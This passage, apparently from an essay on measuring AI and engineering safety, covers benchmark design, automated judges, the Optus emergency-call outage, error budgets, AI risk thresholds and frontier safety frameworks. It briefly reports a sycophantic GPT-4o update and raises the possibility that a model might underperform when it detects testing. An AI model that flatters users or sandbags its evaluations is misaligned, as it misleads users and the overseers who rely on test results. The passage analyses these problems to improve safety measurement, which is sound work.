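OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planning an optional early trial for some updates, and giving hands-on testing more weight. It also said that problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, on the basis of rough measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. The Gemini engineer Tiengo Ferreira left open whether sycophancy was a safety problem or a quality problem, but OpenAI decided to treat it like its other safety risks when approving launches. The new policy departs from the formal definition of safety, because a model can be within every numerical limit and still be blocked from launch.

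### What 210 safety benchmarks count

Developers often judge a model's safety by benchmarks, standard sets of tests for comparing models. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 of them. They recorded which risks each benchmark covers, how it turns results into a measure of risk, and how it connects that measure to events in the world. They classified the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

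| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only for known risks, with predefined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, not longer conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
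| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

A pass-or-fail rate counts a rude reply the same as usable instructions for a weapon. A test of single exchanges could miss a model that becomes more sycophantic over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Only two of the 210 benchmarks looked for unforeseen behaviour.

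Yu and colleagues call the usual structure a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Designers first replace a harm with a set of prompts, then reduce the model's replies to a score, such as the share of harmful requests that it refuses. To connect refusal rates with actual use, Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, using a collection of real chatbot conversations to estimate how common each kind of request is. Their inputs give these results per million requests:

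| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Requests of this kind | Requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 |

The paper gives about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from its formula. With the correct figures, the model refuses a larger share of sexual requests than violent ones but still lets through nearly six times as many sexual requests, because people make them much more often. The adjustment still doesn't measure harm. Answering one request about self-harm could do more harm than answering a thousand for sexual content, and a refusal could also leave a suicidal person without help.

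Yu and colleagues also estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform. They multiply the model's failure rate (0.6%) by the share of requests that try to get round its safeguards (1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (0.2%), the number of requests a year (3.6 million) and the average damages ($31,591), which gives about $14,000 a year. Only the failure rate comes from a benchmark. With higher damages or a much larger platform, the estimate is hundreds of times higher for the same benchmark score.

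### Automated judges

A model can produce far more replies than people have time to read, so developers often use another language model to grade them. Yu and colleagues point out that the verdict of such an automated judge typically stands in for the truth, and the judge's mistakes then become part of the indicator. If p is the true share of bad replies, s is the share of bad replies that the judge catches, and f is the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, then:

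measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the medicines assistant's replies recommends an excessive dose. A judge that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the good replies will flag 1.009% of all replies, about 100 times the true rate. If the true rate doubles, the flagged share rises only to 1.018%, a change nobody is likely to notice. The company could remove the false alarms by having people recheck every flagged reply. To estimate how many bad replies the judge missed, people would also have to check a sample of the replies it passed, and the sample would need to be very large because bad replies are so rare.

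Yu and colleagues encountered the problem in their own trial benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. A language model graded all the replies. On a sample of 30 items, it gave exactly the same grade as an expert 77% of the time. With so few items, the true level of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. In scenarios about suicide attempts, three current models had measured failure rates of 12.5%, 12.5% and 9.7%, and grading errors could easily account for a gap that small. Some disagreements may have been between neighbouring grades and not affected whether a reply passed. But most arose when the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words, and missing implied meanings is a particular worry when teenagers may only hint that they are in danger.

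### When a useful system fails the test

A badly chosen indicator can also make a helpful system look unsafe. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) criticizes a laboratory-safety benchmark whose designers judged current models unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour argues that they should have tested the model together with the researcher it would assist. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards, an AI model notices 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3), compared with 20% for the researcher alone.

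This result depends on the researcher's and the model's mistakes being unrelated. If the model catches only hazards that the researcher would have noticed anyway, the pair still misses 20%. Researchers might also pay less attention once they have an assistant, a risk that Radpour acknowledges. But if the mistakes are unrelated, the pair would do worse than an attentive researcher alone only if the inattentive researcher noticed fewer than a third of hazards. The benchmark's designers were also concerned about models that design or run experiments themselves. A model's own accuracy matters much more there, so a score of 70% could be alarming even if it would be acceptable for an assistant.

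### Better indicators after each failure

Defenders of the definition can reply that people chose poor indicators in these cases and then replaced them. After Texas City, BP began monitoring six measures of process safety across the company. Three are leading indicators, which track conditions that tend to come before accidents, such as overdue inspections. The other three are lagging indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong, such as uncontrolled releases. The Baker Panel and the CSB had each studied a serious failure of measurement, and they asked for better measurement. The panel wanted BP to do more of this kind of monitoring, and the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* contains a recommendation that BP make sure its senior executives use both kinds of indicator.

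A company doesn't have to wait for a disaster before changing its indicators. BP could have learned from Grangemouth to change its own five years before the explosion, and the rising losses of containment were also a warning. This is a good argument for using indicators as triggers and as evidence.

If safety means keeping measured indicators within set limits, the GPT-4o update was safe at launch, because it met OpenAI's standard. Defending this definition by saying that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy concedes too much, because it judges the indicators by the harm they missed. That treats them as evidence of safety rather than as its definition.

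The reply also holds only if people survive the failures they learn from. OpenAI could restore the earlier model in about a day, but BP's later measurements could not help the 15 people who died. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the reactor lid at Davis-Besse could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

An indicator added after a failure may also protect only against a repeat of that failure. The GAO judged that the NRC's reforms had made severe corrosion of a reactor lid unlikely to recur soon, but that an unrelated incident could still happen because the agency had no adequate way to detect early signs of declining safety. The GAO recommended that the NRC develop one, but the NRC refused, saying that collecting such information would involve it in managing the plants.

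## Averages over people, places and time

An indicator can count exactly the right event and still hide a group of people for whom the system fails, because engineers usually average it over everyone who uses the service. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

overall failure rate = (share of events in group 1 × failure rate in group 1) + (share in group 2 × failure rate in group 2) + …

A system can meet a target of 99.9% while failing every time for a group that accounts for less than 0.1% of events, provided it works well enough for everyone else. The group might be the residents of one region, or the people who need the service on a particular night.

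### The Optus emergency-call outage

Early on 18 September 2025, Nokia engineers were upgrading firewalls, which filter network traffic, for Optus, Australia's second-largest telephone company. The first 15 of 18 upgrades had caused no trouble. Before starting the sixteenth, an engineer who had doubts about the procedure isolated the firewall as a precaution, but nobody had diverted the calls that normally passed through it. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not calls to Triple Zero (000), Australia's emergency number. This account comes from Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a critical commentary on the independent review that Optus's board commissioned from the executive Kerry Schott.

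James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* that the review found 455 of 605 emergency calls failed to connect over almost 14 hours, and linked two deaths to the outage. Coroners were still investigating when a Senate inquiry reported in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. A mobile phone that cannot reach Triple Zero through its own network should switch to a rival's, but only 66 callers got through that way. Some phones took 40 to 60 seconds to switch, and Schott thought people in an emergency were unlikely to wait that long on a silent line.

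Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total. In a draft statement two days after the outage, the company said that ordinary calls had been connecting after the upgrade and that national call volumes "did not raise any red flags". Australia's Department of Infrastructure later released the draft.

Telstra, a rival company that answers all Triple Zero calls under a government contract, did not notice the outage either. It told a parliamentary inquiry that call volumes during the outage had stayed within normal daily variation (reported in iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*). Telstra answers about 11.7 million emergency calls a year, or 32,000 a day, so the 455 missing calls amount to 1.4% of an average day's total. It could not see the failures because a call that fails on Optus's network never reaches Telstra.

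The outage lasted so long for other reasons besides the national average. The review found that systems at both companies raised alerts during the upgrade, which engineers attributed to the upgrade, and that the engineers who checked the work afterwards missed a rising rate of failed calls. Five customers told an Optus call centre that they could not reach Triple Zero, but nobody passed this on. Still, an indicator for the affected area would have been hard to overlook, because on average about 33 of the 43 calls made there each hour were failing. Optus fixed the problem within minutes of understanding it.

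### Half of an error budget

Suppose Australia had judged its emergency number as engineers judge a website, by a national target of 99.9% of calls succeeding over 28 days. Based on Telstra's yearly figure, there would be about 898,000 calls in that time, so the error budget would be about 898 failed calls. The outage would have used 455 of these, about half the budget, and the service would have met its target. A second outage of the same size in the same four weeks would have exceeded the budget by only about 12 calls.

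This is an illustration, because the figures come from different counts. Telstra counts the calls it answers from every network, while the 605 are distinct phone numbers, so a person who dialled five times counts once. The gap between the averages is far too large for this to matter:

| What the average covers | Emergency calls | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Affected callers during the outage | 605 | 75% |
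| The whole country for 14 hours | about 18,700 | 2.4% |
| The whole country for 28 days | about 898,000 | 0.05% |
| The whole country for a year | 11.7 million | 0.004% |

A budget also depends on an accurate first count of failures. Early in the afternoon of the outage, Optus told Telstra by text message that the fault had affected only about 10 calls, which would have been 1% of the budget. Optus learned of about 100 affected callers after 8 p.m. and of more than 600 by midnight, according to The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure*.

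Australian law treats emergency-call failures as individual breaches instead of averaging them. SBS News' *ACMA sues Optus over 2025 network outage and failed Triple Zero calls* (2026) reports that the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court on 30 July 2026. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of the duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each breach, or about A$251 million in all. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million over emergency-call failures that included a national outage in November 2023. No ruling in the new case had been reported by early December 2026.

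Another Optus outage, on 11 September 2026, lasted 76 minutes and affected three states (The Straits Times, *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia*, 2026). It blocked 46 emergency calls (Information Age, *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*, 2026), or about 5% of the imaginary budget. Later that month the Senate inquiry recommended mandatory reliability standards for telephone networks. Optus could have met such a standard in September 2025 if it were written as a national monthly average.

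Averaging over smaller areas can expose a local failure sooner, but it can still hide failures that cross the borders between those areas. Within days of the 2025 outage, Optus was monitoring Triple Zero failures state by state. That would have exposed this outage quickly, but at least two of the callers who could not get through were in New South Wales, close enough to South Australia for their phones to connect to towers across the border. A New South Wales average would have combined their failed calls with calls from Sydney, which were connecting normally.

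Smaller groups also make targets harder to use. A 99.9% target would allow half a failure in a district with 500 emergency calls in 28 days, so one dropped call would be a breach. If a company tracks 1,000 districts and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any 28-day window, it will get about ten per window, and the Optus outage shows how readily staff explain an alert away.

### Google's windowed user-uptime

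Google's engineers had a similar problem with Gmail and their other office software, where the usual indicator was the share of requests that succeed. Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Meaningful Availability*, found that this share mostly described a few very busy accounts. In one large group of users, 1% of them made 62% of the requests. Retries distorted it too, because a program that repeats a failed request every few seconds can turn one person's problem into thousands of failures, whereas a person who gives up and goes to lunch adds none. The engineers replaced the share with a measure they call windowed user-uptime, which works in four steps:

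1. Take the log of one user's requests, with the time of each and whether it succeeded.
2. Look at the gap between each request and the next. If the request at the start of the gap succeeded, the gap is uptime; if it failed, the gap is downtime. Ignore gaps longer than a cutoff (30 minutes for Gmail), because the user was probably doing something else.
3. Add up the uptime of all users and divide it by their uptime and downtime together. This gives user-uptime.
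4. Pick a window length, such as an hour, calculate user-uptime for every window of that length in the month or quarter, and keep the lowest score. Repeat this for other lengths, from one minute up to the whole period.

Suppose a woman's requests succeed at 9:00, fail at 9:10 and 9:12, and succeed again at 9:15 and 9:25, when she stops work. She has had 20 minutes of uptime and 5 of downtime, so her user-uptime is 80%, although only 60% of her requests succeeded. If her email program had instead retried every five seconds from 9:10 until 9:15, only 3 of 63 requests would have succeeded, or about 5%. Her user-uptime would still be 80%, which is closer to what she experienced.

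The fourth step distinguishes between services with the same monthly average. Google's file storage service, Drive, and its messaging service, Hangouts, both scored 99.972% for one month. (Google rescaled its published figures to protect commercial data but kept the shape of the curves.) Most of Hangouts' shortfall came from a single episode of about four hours, whereas Drive had short failures all month. An engineer would look for one cause in the first case and a recurring fault in the second. Shortening the window can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged, provided the short windows fit exactly into the long ones. For example, the 24 hours in a day cannot all score better than the day's average.

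A limit on the failure rate over short time windows would also have caught the Australian outage, even without a regional breakdown, if Optus had tracked failures and not just volumes. In the worst 14 hours, the national failure rate was about 2.4%, or 24 times what a 99.9% target allows.

Windowed user-uptime still averages over people. It pools every user in each window, so it can identify the worst hour but not the worst-served customers. Hauer and colleagues say they weight users equally, but their formula gives more weight to people who are active for longer. Google can calculate separate scores for particular organizations and types of request, though someone has to think of the right group to separate out. Google used these scores to notice that one customer with more than 100,000 users had unusually poor results.

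The measure also treats every lost minute as equally bad, which is reasonable for email but not for emergency calls. Taken literally, it would leave out anyone who calls an emergency number once, hears nothing and never calls again, because a single request creates no gap to measure. It also does not account for the quality of successful responses. If an AI system promptly sends dangerous advice, windowed user-uptime counts the minutes that follow as uptime.

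### Small percentages of ChatGPT's users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny percentage meant a very large number of people. The last two columns below show how much of the error budget ChatGPT would use under a hypothetical 99.9% target if it mishandled every such case.

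| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Budget used, counting users | Budget used, counting messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 70% | 10% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 150% | 50% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 150% | 30% |

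If OpenAI counted messages, ChatGPT could respond badly to every message that showed signs of psychosis or mania and use only 10% of the failures the target allows. It could also respond badly to every message about suicide without missing the target. Counting users is much stricter, because somebody in crisis may send only a few worrying messages among hundreds of ordinary ones. Even then, ChatGPT could fail all 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and still meet the target.

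The percentages describe the state people are in, not harm that ChatGPT has done to them. Many of these users would have been ill without it, and some may have had useful replies. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method could considerably alter the estimates. The company does test its models separately for this group. In deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated grading found that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. This result is far more informative for people at risk than an average over all messages would be, although it comes from chosen test cases and depends on the automated grader.

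### Right once and right every time

Averages over attempts can mislead in a similar way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

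The gap between the two scores indicates where the errors fall. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions and answered the rest correctly, it would score 97% on both measures, and its users could learn which questions to avoid. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on every attempt would also score 97% on a single try, but it would get only 86% of questions right five times running (0.97⁵). The real models' errors need not be independent, but many of them must fall on questions that the same model answers correctly at other times. A user who checks one answer and finds it good therefore has less reason to trust the assistant the next day than the single-try score suggests.

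The errors were also concentrated in one type of question, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. A blind person who relies on a model to describe the world could therefore meet many more errors than the overall score implies. Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so these are not error rates for everyday use. They argue more broadly that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

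### Waymo's crash record and its school-bus recall

The strongest case for judging an AI system by an average comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

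In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses with their lights flashing and stop signs out. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such violations since the school year began in August, at least five of them after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. The violations caused no injuries, so they did not affect the crash record. Taxis also encounter stopped school buses for only a tiny part of the day, so even if the violations had begun to injure children, the average injury rate over all miles might have stayed far below that of human drivers.

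Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, had argued before the recall that being safer on average than human drivers is not enough to make a vehicle acceptably safe. Their main example is an imaginary automated driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 1,000 people die on the roads each year, 200 of them pedestrians, the system would cut the total to 500 but raise pedestrian deaths to 400. The average improves because deaths of people in vehicles fall from 800 to 100, but pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use the system, face twice the risk.

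Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. One constraint can be a lower total risk than that of human drivers. Others can limit the risk to particular groups, or require a vehicle to obey traffic laws even where breaking them might prevent crashes. They also want to count patterns of harms that each look minor. Of 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department reported interference from driverless taxis, 11 were around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that frequent emergency calls there probably explain part of the cluster, but a citywide rate would not reveal the cluster.

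Their proposal, like the formal definition of safety by indicators, requires a system to meet every limit, so their objection applies to pooling risks into a single average and not to limits in general. Some of their constraints go further than the formal definition, because they are duties and prohibitions that would be hard to express as rates.

Someone who favours averages can answer that an average includes the lives a system saves. In the imaginary case, a regulator that banned the system to protect pedestrians would prevent 200 pedestrian deaths a year but allow 700 more deaths among people in vehicles. Those 700 people are as real as the pedestrians, even though nobody could name them in advance. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might reduce total safety, but they do not say how large a loss would be too much.

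That answer is strongest when a constraint really does lead to more deaths. Waymo's school-bus violations were not such a case, because its cars did not need to pass stopped buses to avoid other crashes. The company could therefore correct the fault and keep whatever benefit the average reflects. Koopman and Widen note that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, already looks for specific faults and patterns of harm, and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall record.

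Breaking results down by group can answer part of the criticism. Kusano and colleagues reported pedestrian injuries separately, so readers can see that Waymo did not improve its total at pedestrians' expense, as the imaginary system did. But their breakdown had no category for children getting off a school bus.

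## Setting the limit and acting when it is crossed

Once an organization has chosen what to count and how to average it, someone has to set the limit, which the formal definition of safety doesn't specify. People usually base the limit on the system's past record, what the public will tolerate, or an estimate of the harm a given limit would allow. They also have to decide what to do when the system crosses the limit, or setting it will have no effect.

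### Alert levels from past performance

In civil aviation, an airline or a national authority can derive its triggers from its own past data. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* sets three alert levels by adding one, two and three standard deviations to the average of an indicator's readings over the preceding period. (A standard deviation measures how far the readings typically lie from their average.) In ICAO's example, the yearly rates from 2012 to 2015 are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Their average is 3 and each lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the alert levels for 2016 are 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

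Because the levels depend on the preceding years, a bad year loosens the next. Suppose the rate in 2016 is 6, and the authority again uses the latest four years:

| Alert levels for | Rates used | Average | Standard deviation | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2017 | 2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

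A rate of 5 would have crossed all three levels in 2016 but crosses none in 2017, because the bad year raised both the average and the standard deviation. If the rate instead rises by the same amount every year, each new reading lies about 2.2 standard deviations above the average of the previous four. It then crosses the second level every year but never the third, however high the rate climbs.

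Alert levels of this kind are good at detecting change, so they are useful triggers, but they are a poor guide to what is acceptable. An airline with a terrible but steady record sets off few alerts. An excellent airline with four identical years has a standard deviation of zero, so any rise sets off all three alerts.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a limit of this type for AI that speeds up AI research. They do not try to model the harm, because such an acceleration has never happened before. A model would cross their limit by making AI progress at least five times faster than the existing trend for at least three months. This limit also depends on the choice of trend. If the pace of progress doubled and companies accepted that as the new trend, a model would have to reach ten times the original pace to cross the limit.

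### Limits from what people tolerate

A company that runs a web service can find out what its users tolerate, because they complain or leave. It is harder to learn what risk of death people tolerate, because they may not know they face the risk or may be unable to avoid it.

As Khlaaf and Myers West recount in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk, recommended that the risk from nuclear power be no greater than the everyday risks people normally accept. That limit is about one death a year for every 10,000 people, or 100 deaths a year in a city of a million. Accepting the risk of driving to work does not mean accepting an equal risk from a power station, and Starr recognized that what people accept depends on how they perceive and judge a risk.

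Starr also observed that people may care how a harm is spread as well as how large it is. On what he called an individual scale of values, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. An error budget that counted days of disability would treat the two as equal.

### Limits from expected harm

A more direct method is to work out how much harm a limit would allow. Anterola and colleagues do this for cyberattacks and try to do it for biological weapons. For each route that attackers can take, they estimate:

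expected harm = number of attacks a year × chance that an attack succeeds × harm from a successful attack

They calculate this once with the AI model available and once without it, and add up the differences over all routes. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers and lower if the company restricts access. It can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model, because users can then remove its safeguards.

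The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and calculates that open access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. It compares this with $1 billion, the damage at which a single incident counts as a catastrophe under SB-53, a California law on advanced AI. To reduce the expected added harm to that level, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what open access gives them (1 ÷ 68). The paper acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

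Many of the inputs are rough guesses. The $500 billion could plausibly be between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues chose the release factors themselves and left out the help AI gives defenders. Even if defenders cancelled all the extra harm from common crimes such as phishing, about $18 billion would remain. The conclusion that harm from open access exceeds $1 billion is therefore much more reliable than the 1.5% figure.

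The limit they propose is based on an observed jump in what models can do, not on these figures. A model crosses it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network at least some of the time, using no more than 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). No model released before 2026 had done so. In tests of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The estimate of expected harm gives a reason to worry about this ability.

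To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. The opposite error may matter more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, and would then appear to be under the limit.

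### Why there is no such limit for biological weapons

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a limit. An attacker has to get through several stages, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. AI help with a stage that attackers already pass 80% of the time can raise their overall chance by at most a quarter, while help with a stage they pass 1% of the time could multiply it by up to 100. A useful limit would therefore need a test that detects help with the hardest stages, which depend on materials and laboratory skill. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, and no accepted test covers the whole process.

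Nobody can check the estimates against experience, either. Cyberattacks happen constantly, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts, the success rate and the death toll would all have to come from experts' judgement.

Anthropic has tested how much its models help people write laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without margins of error, so chance could explain the whole pattern. A model might also have performed below its ability if it detected that it was being tested.

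*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the gap between benchmark scores and actual harm and similar gaps in other areas. For example, records of past incidents often leave out what the AI contributed. Most current risk models also assume that their inputs are independent, although ten inputs form 45 pairs, any of which could be correlated.

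### A budget of zero

Google's engineers popularized the error budget, and some of them now argue that it does not suit every loss. In an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, they write that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that some losses in Google's current products "must never occur". These losses include privacy breaches, lost data and failures to comply with regulations, and the budget for them is zero.

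This argument is strongest for irreversible losses. Users can catch up after an hour of downtime, but a company cannot take back a leaked medical record. A budget also records nothing until a loss occurs, even if the danger has been present for weeks, as it was before a Google outage in 2021.

The difficulty is that absolute prevention can have unlimited cost. Suppose a company that stores medical records has a 1% chance of a leak each year, and each tenfold reduction costs ten times as much as the one before:

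| Reduction in the yearly chance of a leak | Extra cost a year | Cost per leak prevented |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 0.1% | $1 million | $111 million |
| From 0.1% to 0.01% | $10 million | $11 billion |
| From 0.01% to 0.001% | $100 million | $1.1 trillion |

No amount of spending brings the chance of a leak to zero, so the company accepts some rate of leaks wherever it stops. At some point, the money would prevent more harm if spent on something else. The only way to be certain of preventing leaks is not to store the records, which is sometimes the right decision but could harm patients whose doctors need them. A limit of zero leaks can also conflict with a limit of zero data loss, because extra copies of the records protect against loss but add more places where a leak could happen.

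In Google Prodcast's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says that every loss on his Google team's list is unacceptable by definition, but that the team ranks the ways a loss could happen partly by how much it would cost to prevent them. If 20% of the cost removes 80% of the problems, they may settle for that. Snover says the Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers who developed the method his team uses are stricter. He calls them "sort of absolutists", who expect the designers of a nuclear plant or an aircraft carrier to solve every problem, and he thinks this doesn't work for commercial software.

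A budget of zero is also a poor release rule at large scale. If an assistant sends 10 million replies in each window and leaks data once in 10 million replies on average, about 63% of windows will contain at least one leak. A company that stopped all releases after every leak would have releases on hold most of the time, and its managers would soon grant exceptions.

A budget of zero makes more sense for choices than for accidents. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit certain risks instead of managing them. A country can comply fully with such a ban by not making the weapon, and a company can comply fully with a rule never to release an untested model or never to trade users' privacy for a faster launch. But a company cannot guarantee that no leak will ever happen, so for leaks a budget of zero is best understood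 as a duty to investigate every one and treat none as permitted.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

The companies that build the most capable models set their own limits in frontier safety frameworks, policies that list dangerous capabilities and say what the company will do if a model acquires them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

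One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on these criteria. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, for example, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. Most companies also did not commit to major steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" instead. Several judged their risks relative to those of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

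The scores are limited because they measure what companies have promised in writing, which may be more or less than what they do, and because one of the assessors led the earlier work that supplied the benchmark. Higher scores seem possible, since a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would get 54%.

A numerical limit also needs a justification. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticized the first version of Anthropic's framework for giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe without rigorously justifying those figures. Kasirzadeh warned that a company could argue for a higher death toll in the definition to place its own model in a lower risk class.

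Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, object to developers making this decision at all. Their paper is mainly about military uses of AI, but the argument applies more widely. They hold that a society has to decide through its elected representatives and regulators how much risk to accept, and that AI companies have taken over the decision while governments have failed to make it. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technical expert's role ends with measuring the risk, and that letting experts decide is a mark of an autocratic society.

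Better measurement would not answer this objection, because even if the estimate of $68 billion were exact, someone would still have to decide whether $1 billion is an acceptable loss and who should bear it. Developers can reply that a company's own limit is better than none while governments have not set one. SB-53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but leaves each company to write its own framework. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, so it may take on more legal risk by writing a precise limit than a vague one. Starr's proposal for nuclear power suggests a better division of labour, in which an engineer recommends and explains a figure and a public body decides whether to adopt it.

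### What GitLab does when a team overspends

GitLab runs a platform that software developers use to store and test code. Its published policy, *Engineering Error Budgets*, sets a target of 99.95%, which allows each team about 20 minutes of failures in 28 days. A team that exceeds this budget must put reliability work ahead of new features. If it does so for three months in a row, it may face further restrictions on new features.

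Teams can also ask for exceptions, for example when they have planned the necessary repairs but have not yet found the money for them, or when a significant business goal is temporarily more important and the reliability of GitLab.com is not directly affected. A product director and a senior infrastructure manager must approve each exception, and the team must set a date for reviewing it. One team received a target of 99.79% so that it could concentrate on long-term work. This target allows about 85 minutes of failures, more than four times the usual budget.

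These exceptions fit the view in *Unsafe at any AUC* that error budgets formalize the politics. Business goals can still override reliability, but the policy then requires a written reason, two named approvers and a review date, so colleagues can see who accepted the risk and for how long.

### OpenAI's thresholds and pauses

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, overseen by a board committee. These leaders have more discretion than GitLab's managers because they judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, whereas GitLab's monitoring system counts the minutes.

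OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026. The first time, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

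OpenAI also introduced a rule for alerts. It aims for its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. Staff therefore know in advance what to do when they are unsure, and the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

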